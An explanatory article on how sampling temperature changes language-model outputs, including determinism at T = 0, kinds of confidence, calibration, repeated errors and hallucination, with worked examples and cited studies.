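# Adaptive sampling temperature and confident answers from language models: what it changes and what it does not

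## What does temperature change when a model writes an answer?

Sampling temperature, written T, is a number that sets how strongly a language model favours the most likely next words when it writes an answer. A lower T favours them more strongly, so answers to a repeated question vary less. Many applications fix T in advance, but adaptive methods set it with a rule or a trained component. Per-question adaptation chooses one temperature for the whole answer, while per-token adaptation chooses a new one at every step. One reason to adapt T is that the best value can differ between questions. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) found that no single temperature worked best for every question in a set of competition mathematics problems.

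People often lower the temperature to get steadier, surer answers and, they hope, fewer hallucinations. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the supplied source does not support. Answers can be consistent and still false, since a model can give the same wrong answer a thousand times in a row. To judge whether a lower temperature also makes answers more accurate, it helps to know that temperature acts after the model has scored its options and just before the software picks one.

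### From scores to a word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the cycle in detail. The model condenses the prompt and everything it has written so far into a list of numbers. It then compares that list with another list, learned in training, for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives the token a raw score, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The decoder, the part of the software that picks tokens, draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The cycle then repeats with the longer text.

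Temperature enters at the softmax. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The top of the fraction makes every score positive, and the bottom, a sum over the whole vocabulary, makes the results add up to 1. At T = 1 the logits go in unchanged. A T below 1 stretches the gaps between them and a T above 1 shrinks them. The exact effect shows up when one token's probability is divided by another's, because the bottom of the fraction cancels:

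log(p_i / p_j) = (z_i − z_j) / T

The left-hand side is the log-odds of token i against token j. Temperature only multiplies each log-odds by 1/T, relative to its value at T = 1. Since T is positive, the sign never changes, so the tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and, to keep things simple, each candidate answer is a single token. At T = 1 the model gives Canberra 50%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 20%. Other temperatures give these figures:

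| T | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% |

(Rounding makes the second row add up to 101.) At T = 1, the odds of Canberra against Sydney are 5 to 3, or 1.67. Halving T doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds, giving 2.78. Doubling T reduces the odds to their square root, 1.29.

The formula can't be used for the first row because it would divide by zero. Software that accepts T = 0 usually skips the random draw and always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The formula approaches the same result as T shrinks towards 0, provided that one token scores strictly higher than the rest. If two tokens tie for the top score, the formula's limit splits the probability between them, while a greedy decoder typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

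The decoder generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the candidate whose stretch of the line contains it. At T = 1, Canberra has the stretch from 0 to 0.5 and Sydney the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, so a draw of 0.6 produces Sydney. At T = 0.5, Canberra's stretch reaches to 0.66, and the same draw produces Canberra. Lowering the temperature moves the boundaries but doesn't change how the number is drawn. An algorithm generates these "random" numbers, and anyone who fixes its starting value, the seed, gets the same numbers again. In a demonstration by Hydari and Iqbal, two copies of the small model GPT-2, sampling with the same seed at T = 0.8 under matched conditions, write the same text.

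Gaps between logits in real models can be much wider than in the Canberra example, and then temperature has little effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model was told to pick among five options with probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%. The model's top logit was more than 16 above the next one. By the paper's calculation, only a temperature of about 56 would bring the top two options back to 40 against 30, but the programming interface allowed no more than 2. At T = 2, a gap of 16 still leaves odds of about 3,000 to 1, so every available temperature gives practically the same answer.

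### What stays fixed, and what one token can change

Changing the temperature does not change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt, or the logits at a given point in the text. The model samples Canberra more often at T = 0.5, but there is no more evidence for that answer than before. If the model had ranked Sydney first, lowering the temperature would have pushed Sydney's probability toward 100% in the same way. Temperature scaling uses the same formula for a different purpose, which is to make a model's reported probabilities match its accuracy.

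Temperature acts on the logits at a given point in the text, and each token drawn becomes part of the text that the model scores next. If the model draws Sydney, the logits for the next token differ from those that would have followed Canberra, and no choice of T turns one set into the other. In ordinary prose, this may change only the wording, but it can also change what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund. The model's next tokens may form a command to look up the order or a command to pass the case to a human. The surrounding software carries out the command, and the outcome becomes part of the text for the next round. With their made-up logits, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order from 64% to 87% and reduces the probability of passing the case on from 20% to 9%. A lower temperature therefore makes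 the agent less likely to pass the case on, but does not reverse that choice once the agent has made it.

Small chances of branching add up over a long answer. If a text has 100 tokens and every step offers two candidates at odds of 99 to 1, the chance of drawing the more likely token every time is only 37% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the odds at each step become 9,801 to 1, and the chance rises to 99%. Halving the temperature can therefore make a model write the same text on nearly every run, when before it wrote a different one on most runs, without changing any logit.

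Temperature works on one token at a time, and the most likely tokens do not always lead to the most likely whole answer. Suppose the first token is A with 60% probability or B with 40%, and A then continues in two equally likely ways while B continues in only one. The three complete answers have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Greedy decoding takes A at the first step, so it never reaches the 40% answer. For one-token answers such as Canberra, the most likely token is also the most likely answer. For longer ones, "the model's likeliest answer" is shorthand for the answer produced by taking the top token at each step.

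### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being chosen. Truncation methods remove the low-ranked tokens, then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p (nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the Canberra example at T = 1, top-k with k = 2, top-p with p = 0.75 and min-p with a fraction of one half all drop Melbourne and keep the other two. If the software applies temperature before truncation, temperature can change which tokens are kept. At T = 2, top-p and min-p also keep Melbourne, while top-k still drops it. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) describes this dependence as a weakness of such methods, since a threshold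 that suits one temperature can let in a long tail of poor tokens at a higher one.

### Why T = 0 does not guarantee identical answers

A model can give different answers to the same question even at T = 0, although greedy decoding is deterministic in theory. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who use model output as data, lists four sources of variation: deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, expert routing and silent model updates. Setting T to 0 removes only deliberate sampling.

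Rounding matters because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model's logits come from enormous numbers of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in 2025 that rounding alone does not explain the variation, since repeating the same multiplication on the same data and the same graphics chip gives exactly the same result. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the low-level routines add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. How busy the server is can therefore affect the last digits of each user's logits.

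Such a difference is too small to overturn a lead of 50 to 30. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens nearly tie, a change in the last bit can swap first and second place. From then on the text is different, and so are all later logits.

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab observed this when they gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so the texts first differed only in wording. When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The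 fix slows generation. In a separate timing test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of their two versions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that deterministic serving reduces throughput by roughly a third and notes that hosted services don't guarantee determinism.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, a step called expert routing. The choice of sub-network is calculated, not random, but Hydari and Iqbal note that in a working service it can interact with batch composition and load balancing. In a silent update, the provider changes the model or its software but keeps the old name. To limit the effect of such changes, *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, ran the methods it compared on the same day and froze the model version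 where the provider allowed it.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the variation that remains at T = 0 as a temperature. They asked hosted models each question 100 times at T = 0, measured how often the answers matched word for word, and looked for the temperature at which two small models on a stable local set-up varied as much. The estimates were about 0.075 for GPT-4.1-nano, 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave identical answers throughout. These figures are rough, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The two local models gave different estimates for GPT-4.1-nano (0.05 and 0.10), and three of the four hosted models were asked only 30 questions. The answers were also cut off at 32 tokens, which is too short to show the Feynman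 split.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested two small models as clinical agents. Twelve greedy set-ups (T = 0) each gave the same text in all 20 runs when they had the server to themselves. With other traffic on the server, four of the twelve gave more than one text, but the medical orders did not change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats this effect as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which can also affect answers sampled above T = 0, though the deliberate randomness makes it harder to notice there.

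Users cannot set the temperature on some models, so they cannot choose T = 0. This is common among reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, had to omit the setting from its requests to some of these models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models sampled at an internal default and that, according to DeepSeek's documentation, setting the temperature raises no error but has no effect. An adaptive method cannot adjust the temperature of such a model unless the provider builds the method in.

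## What can it mean for an answer to be more confident?

Calling a model's answer confident can mean any of five things, and temperature does not affect them all in the same way. A sharper token distribution puts more of the probability on one token. Agreement means that the model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Stated confidence is how sure the answer sounds, or the percentage the model attaches to it. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Reliability means that people can depend on the answer, which requires it to be right.

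An example can separate these senses. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns a probability of 60% to Sydney and 40% to Canberra. Of ten answers sampled at T = 1, six name Sydney, while all ten do at T = 0. Every answer has the same assured tone and includes a stated confidence of 95%.

| Sense | How to measure it | At T = 1 | At T = 0 | Effect of a lower T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
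| Sharper token distribution | Probability of the top token, or entropy | 60% | 100% | Direct |
| Agreement | Share of runs with the commonest answer | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Indirect, usually upward |
| Stated confidence | The percentage given, or a rating of the wording | 95% | 95% | Indirect, in either direction |
| Calibration | Gap between confidence and accuracy | 55 points | 95 points | Indirect, in either direction |
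| Being right | Comparison with a trusted source | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Indirect, in either direction |

Calibration is a property of many answers, so the table gives only this question's contribution. Lowering the temperature made the model's answers perfectly consistent but eliminated the correct ones. The tone stayed the same, so it gave the user no warning.

### Model belief and model choice

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. In the Sydney case, it falls from 0.97 bits at T = 1 to 0.89 at T = 0.5 and 0 at T = 0. The logits stay the same, so confidence read from the rescaled probabilities partly reflects the temperature setting.

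*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) uses a different measure, the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Temperature can change this score even when the score is computed from the original logits, because the model samples unlikely tokens more often at higher temperatures. In the study's tests, OLMoE-7B's score was lower at high temperatures, while Qwen2.5-3B's stayed fairly stable.

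Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, distinguish what a model picks from the probabilities behind the pick. "Model choice" is the option named in one run. "Model belief" is the set of probabilities at the token where the answer settles on an option, rescaled so that the options add up to 1:

b(j) = P(j) / Σ_k P(k)

Here P(j) is the probability of option j at that token, and the sum covers all the options. The authors use "belief" as a label and take no position on whether models have beliefs. At T = 1 with no truncation, a run that has reached the deciding token picks option j with probability b(j). Belief averaged over many runs therefore equals the share of runs that choose j.

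To test this, they had GPT-4o choose between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, or neither. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents. They ran the prompt 1,000 times at T = 1 for each of the 16 prices, and the two measures, choice and belief, gave almost the same average. Choice was much noisier because it records only which option the model picked in each run, while belief records how close the decision was. They calculated that choice would need about 24 times as many runs to estimate Pampers' share as well as belief does.

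They then varied the temperature with Pampers at 31 cents, a price at which the model favoured it. Below T = 1, the model chose Pampers more often than at T = 1, but its average belief stayed close to the T = 1 share. The lower temperature exaggerated the preference in the model's choices without strengthening the preference itself much, if at all. Likewise, in the Sydney case, the model makes the same choice ten times at T = 0 with a belief of 60%.

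The model's belief can change slightly with temperature, because temperature also affects the words that come before the brand name, and these change the logits at the deciding token. The format of the answer matters too. When Sun and Zhang required a single word, the model's choices changed more sharply with price.

To measure agreement, researchers must decide when two answers count as the same. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) gives the example of a model that may answer "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh" or "Glasgow". These are three different texts but only two different answers. Studies of open-ended questions therefore often group answers by meaning before measuring agreement. A lower temperature usually raises agreement in both wording and meaning, but the wording can still vary when the meaning no longer does.

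### Why temperature has no direct route to tone

A stated percentage is easy to record, but tone has to be interpreted. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a language model to rate how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, from its tone alone, ignoring whether it is true. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, instead asked people to read answers with various hedges and give the lowest and highest confidence that each wording could convey. For English, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide, so a phrase such as "probably" doesn't correspond to one number.

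Temperature rescales the logits of "probably" and "definitely" in the same way as those of "Canberra" and "Sydney", so lowering it makes the most common wording more common. Suppose that at T = 1 a model opens its answer with "It is" 80% of the time and with "I think it is" 20% of the time. If each opening is treated as a single choice, halving T squares the odds, from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the model opens with "It is" 94% of the time. If the model had preferred "I think it is" by the same margin, halving T would have raised that hedged opening to 94% instead.

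Greedy decoding can also change the average confidence a model states as a percentage. A model that writes 90% in six runs out of ten and 50% in the other four has an average stated confidence of 74%. Greedy decoding raises the average to 90%, because 90% is the more common figure. If the proportions were reversed, greedy decoding would lower the average from 66% to 50%.

Temperature can also affect tone by changing which answers appear. If the model hedged whenever it named Canberra but never when it named Sydney, T = 0 would remove the hedges along with the correct answers. In the case above, the tone is the same for both cities, so temperature cannot affect it in this way.

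### Does stated confidence change with temperature?

There is little direct evidence, because most studies of stated confidence keep the temperature fixed. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They gave 296 forecasting questions to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events and attach a probability to each answer. They drew ten answers per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for a total of 29,600 answers.

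Lowering the temperature made the model's forecasts much more repeatable, but over most of the range it barely changed their stated confidence or accuracy. As the temperature fell from T = 2.0 to T = 0.2, the average share of runs giving the most common answer to a question rose from 30% to 66%, and the average number of different answers per question fell from 3.5 to 1.9. Between T = 0.2 and about 1.6, average stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37%. At higher temperatures the model began to produce malformed answers, and accuracy dropped to 33% at T = 2.0.

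Another of the team's experiments suggests a reason. Using a larger model from the same family, they compared the confidence it stated after a chain of reasoning with the confidence it stated when forced to answer immediately. The two were nearly identical, question by question. If stated confidence depends mostly on the question, the line of reasoning the decoder samples should have little effect on it.

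The sweep covers only one small, specialised model, and the prompt described a scoring rule that penalised misplaced confidence. An average can also stay flat when increases on some questions cancel decreases on others. The result concerns only numbers, so it does not show whether the wording of ordinary answers would be equally stable.

For general-purpose models, the evidence concerns the distribution of stated confidence scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common scores made up 78 to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL, a small model that also reads images, stated 0.90 in almost every case. When a model gives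 the same score that often, lowering the temperature can do little to make its scores more uniform.

Dai and Wang also ran two of their models on general-knowledge questions at T = 0, 0.3 and 1. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0, the share of GPT-5.2's confidence scores that were multiples of five rose from 88% to 94%, and the entropy of its scores fell from 1.72 to 1.48 bits. LLaMA-4-Maverick showed the same pattern. These shifts are consistent with lower temperature making scores that were already likely more frequent, but they don't show whether average confidence rose or fell. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better at T = 0.

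*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines whether a model's self-rated confidence predicts whether it follows a document that contradicts it. On average, models rated their confidence higher when they resisted the document than when they followed it. Rerunning GPT-4o at temperature 1, with 200 further requests, did not weaken this link. The rerun is small, and it tests how confidence relates to behaviour more than how high the confidence is.

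A stated probability may also not match the model's own choices. In the nappy experiment, GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when it was the cheaper brand and chose it less often as its price rose. When Sun and Zhang asked the model for the probability that it would buy Pampers, its answers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price. The model generates a stated probability as new text with its own logits, and that text need not match the probabilities behind the choice.

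Ratings of other things can be just as insensitive to temperature. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had six models play people from the United States, Mexico and Chile and rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express emotions such as pride or guilt. They used the entropy of the ratings to calculate how many points on the scale were effectively in use. The models averaged 2.8 points when playing Americans, compared with 4.9 for real participants.

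They then raised each model's temperature to the highest value at which it still wrote coherently. For most models, the spread of ratings did not change significantly. Ratings from Qwen and DeepSeek became more varied, but Qwen's matched the human pattern less well than before. The experiment tested only higher temperatures and concerned emotions, so it bears on stated confidence only by analogy. It does show that a model can keep giving much the same number at a higher temperature.

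### Calibration and being right

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Sarfati and colleagues found errors of 0.11 to 0.15 (11 to 15 percentage points) across their temperature sweep, and the model was overconfident at every temperature. In a further test at T = 1, answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

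Calibration depends on which kind of confidence is compared with accuracy. If confidence is measured by how often repeated samples agree, greedy decoding gives 100% confidence on every question, including those the model always gets wrong. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that models grading other models' work were worst calibrated at T = 0, and that most were best calibrated near T = 0.7.

Different measures of confidence disagree even when the temperature stays the same. Terranova and colleagues compared four of them in 23 versions of open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement over ten samples, hedged wording and stated percentages. In a smaller check with open-ended answers, hedged wording did better than token probabilities, but both were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.49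 and 0.54. A model's tone is therefore a poor guide to its probabilities, and neither can replace checking the answer.

Temperature changes accuracy only by changing how often the model gives each answer. In the Sydney case, a lower T makes the wrong answer more frequent. If Canberra had been the answer with 60% probability, the same setting would have raised accuracy from 60% to 100%.

### Repeated agreement is not independent confirmation

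Agreement among ten people can be strong evidence if they formed their views separately. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time about which of two cities is the capital, and their errors are unrelated. If the two cities seemed equally likely beforehand and all ten people name the same one, the odds in its favour are 1.5 (60/40) to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1.

Ten runs of one model don't work like this, because they share the same weights and the same prompt. At T = 0 the other nine runs practically repeat the first, so they add no evidence about the capital. At T = 1 the random draws are separate, but they all come from the same probabilities. A thousand runs would measure the 60 to 40 split in favour of Sydney more precisely, but they wouldn't help the user find out whether Sydney is the capital.

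Some users read repetition as confirmation. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), an interview study, five participants used language models to find out whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another, after seeing the same response ten times, thought the model might be "drawing from a reliable source or database". Jupiter is denser, so their trust did no harm, but the same reasoning would have led them to trust a repeated error. Five people are too few to show how common this inference is. In the Sydney case, a user who asks ten times at T = 1 sees four answers that name Canberra and has a reason to look it up. At T = 0, none of the answers name Canberra, so the user doesn't get that warning.

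## Why does a lower temperature remove some errors and repeat others?

Lowering the temperature makes a model's likeliest answer more frequent. This removes errors on questions where that answer is right and repeats them on questions where it is wrong. With the probabilities from the Canberra example (50%, 30% and 20% at T = 1), the chance of a correct answer depends on where the right one ranks:

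| Rank of the right answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 66% | 100% |
| Second | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Third | 20% | 11% | 0% |

Most sets of questions mix some where the model ranks the right answer first with others where it ranks it lower. Suppose the right answer ranks first on 60% of the questions and second on the rest, and that at T = 1 the model gives its first-ranked answer a probability of 50% and its second 30%. Accuracy is then 42% at T = 1 (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30), 49% at T = 0.5 and 60% at T = 0, so greedy decoding (T = 0) gives the highest accuracy in this example.

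If the right answer ranks first on only 30% of the questions, accuracy is 36.0% at T = 1, 36.3% at T = 0.5 and 30% at T = 0. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy by 16 points on those questions and lowers it by 6 points on the rest, a slight gain overall. Lowering T from 0.5 to 0 raises accuracy by another 34 points on the first group but lowers it by another 24 points on the second, a clear loss overall. Accuracy is highest, at 36.4%, when T is about 0.6.

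A short calculation shows where the dividing line lies. Let w be the share of questions on which the right answer ranks first, which is also the accuracy of greedy decoding. Let r = 0.6^(1/T) and s = 0.4^(1/T) be the odds of the second and third answers against the first. Then

accuracy − w = [(1 − 2w) r − w s] / (1 + r + s)

If w is at least one half, the right-hand side is never positive, so no temperature beats greedy decoding. If w is below one half, the right-hand side becomes positive once T is low enough, because s shrinks faster than r. Some temperature above zero is then better than greedy decoding.

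Lowering the temperature T can at first raise the probability of a right answer that ranks second. As T falls, an answer gains probability for as long as its logit is above the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. Suppose that at T = 1 a wrong answer has 40%, the right one has 35%, and 25 others have 1% each. At T = 0.5 the right answer rises to 43%, because the 25 others lose almost all of their probability. It then falls to 37% at T = 0.25 and to 0% at T = 0. A moderate reduction in temperature can therefore help on a question that greedy decoding always gets wrong.

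### Sampling slips and settled errors

A sampling slip is an error that the decoder draws by chance although the model's likeliest answer is right. A settled error is itself the model's likeliest answer, so greedy decoding repeats it. When the likeliest answer is wrong, the decoder can also draw a different wrong answer. The two sets of questions above break down as follows, with rounded figures:

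| Right answer ranks first on | T | Correct | Sampling slips | Settled errors | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of questions | 1 | 42% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% of questions | 0.5 | 49% | 21% | 26% | 4% |
| 60% of questions | 0 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% of questions | 1 | 36.0% | 15% | 35% | 14% |
| 30% of questions | 0.5 | 36.3% | 10% | 46% | 7% |
| 30% of questions | 0 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

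Settled errors double in both sets when the temperature drops from T = 1 to T = 0. Accuracy still rises in the first set because the slips disappear.

In real models the gains and losses can nearly cancel. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compared greedy answers with randomly sampled ones from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On trivia questions, 63% of the greedy answers and 64% of the sampled ones were right. On maths questions the figures were 55% and 52%.

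To test how consistently models repeat wrong answers, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model got wrong with greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to each at T = 0.5. They labelled an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. Both groups consist of settled errors, since all of them came from greedy decoding. The test for self-consistency is strict. A wrong answer with a 95% chance on each draw would appear in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. The 50% answer in the example above, which has a 66% chance at T = 0.5, would almost never pass.

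The test covered nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed at about the same level or rose slightly. The models are from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones. If it does, self-consistent errors, which no practical temperature setting removes, make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

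Asking a second model with different weights is a better check than asking the same model again, because it can expose an error that the first model repeats every time. In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

### "I don't know" is one of the answers

Temperature rescales the probability of "I don't know" by the same rule as any other answer. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known author. At T = 1, the model gives one wrong date with probability 30%, "I don't know" with 20%, and five other dates, one of them right, with 10% each. At T = 0.5, the wrong date rises to 50% and "I don't know" to 22%. At T = 0, the model never says "I don't know" and gives every user the same wrong date.

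If the two leading answers swap places, "I don't know" starts at 30% and rises to 50% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0. At T = 0, the model never gives a false date, but it never gives the right one either. That is a good tradeoff on this question, but on one where "I don't know" leads with 40% and the right answer has 35%, greedy decoding would lose the 35% chance of being right.

Training largely determines whether a model ranks a guess above an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests push models toward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. If each wrong answer were penalized one point, the same guess would lose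 0.4 points on average, so abstaining would be better. The paper proposes stating such penalties in the test instructions. A model tuned to score well on right-or-wrong tests will tend to rank a guess above an abstention, and a low temperature then makes it repeat that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also gives an example in which variation was useful. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The disagreement is a clear sign that the model was guessing, and greedy decoding would have hidden it by giving the same date each time.

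### Sharpening each token differs from sharpening whole answers

In answers longer than one token, lowering the temperature sharpens the probability distribution at each step without accounting for how the probability divides later. Suppose an answer can open with A, at 40%, or B, at 60%, and that A has only one continuation while B has ten equally likely ones. The most likely complete answer is the one that opens with A, at 40% against 6% for each of the others, but a lower temperature makes the model open with B more often.

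| | A | Each of the ten B answers |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40% | 6% |
| Squaring token probabilities (T = 0.5) | 31% | 6.9% |
| Squaring whole-answer probabilities | 82% | 1.8% |

Lowering the temperature compares 0.4² with 0.6², so A loses ground. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers compares 0.4² with ten times 0.06², so A gains. In general, with α = 1/T, the two methods give an opening these weights:

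temperature: (Σ p(answer))^α

whole-answer sharpening: Σ p(answer)^α

Both sums are over all complete answers that begin with that opening. If A is right, greedy decoding produces a settled error even though the most likely complete answer is correct.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* selected trivia questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually answered correctly over repeated samples. A majority vote among the samples was right on 99% of them, as expected from how they were chosen, but greedy decoding, which takes the top token at each step, was right on only 88%. On most of the questions it missed, greedy decoding therefore gave an answer that was not the model's most common one.

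Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the two kinds of sharpening differ and built a method that approximates the whole-answer kind, since doing it directly would require a normalising sum over every possible text. Their method writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then scores the old and new versions by their whole-text probabilities raised to the power α, correcting for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each one. A higher-scoring new version always replaces the old one, and a lower-scoring one does so with a probability that depends on the difference in score. After ten such attempts, the method moves on to the next block. Given enough attempts, this procedure (Metropolis–Hastings sampling) draws texts with the intended probabilities.

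They tested it with α = 4 on three small models and compared it with GRPO, a common method of further training by reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of problems solved in one attempt:

| Model and test | T = 1 | Low temperature | Whole-answer sharpening | GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
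| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graduate-level science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On the maths problems, an ordinary low temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained. This suggests that many of the errors at T = 1 were slips in a long chain of working. Whole-answer sharpening adds the other 6 points but leaves a quarter of the problems unsolved. The authors estimate that it generates almost nine times as many tokens as a single ordinary answer.

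More sharpening is not always better, even when it is applied to whole answers. Accuracy on the maths problems was highest at α = 4, and Karan and Du note that the most probable text isn't necessarily the best reasoning. One possible reason is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the ten B continuations in the example above are all wordings of one answer, that answer has a total probability of 60%, yet sharpening whole texts promotes the less likely answer, A. A vote that groups samples by meaning would then favour B.

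### Why models that predict well still make things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that errors get built into a model's probabilities partly for a statistical reason, which would remain even if the training data contained no errors. Some facts follow no pattern, such as who ate what for lunch on a given day. A model that has learned how often people mention such facts must assign some probability to facts absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish these from the far more numerous falsehoods of the same kind, so most of that probability goes to false claims.

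The share of training facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how much to reserve. If many facts have turned up only once so far, many more have probably not turned up at all. With probability at least 1 − q, their bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/q − √(6 ln(6/q) / n)

Here n is the number of training documents, and there are at least e^s falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms are tiny when n and s are large. If half of the lunch reports appear once, a calibrated model invents about half of the lunch reports it writes.

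The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the model writes without a prompt and that the documents are independent, contain only true claims, and have at most one claim each. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions with weaker assumptions. In one of these, the error term grows with the size of the training set, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound becomes uninformative once that set is large enough relative to the number of unseen claims. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the data, or errors in arithmetic.

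Here, a model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability have an average frequency in real text equal to that probability. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines claims as meanings, so paraphrases count as one claim. Temperature acts on tokens, not meanings, so we cannot infer its effect on this calibration directly from the value of T.

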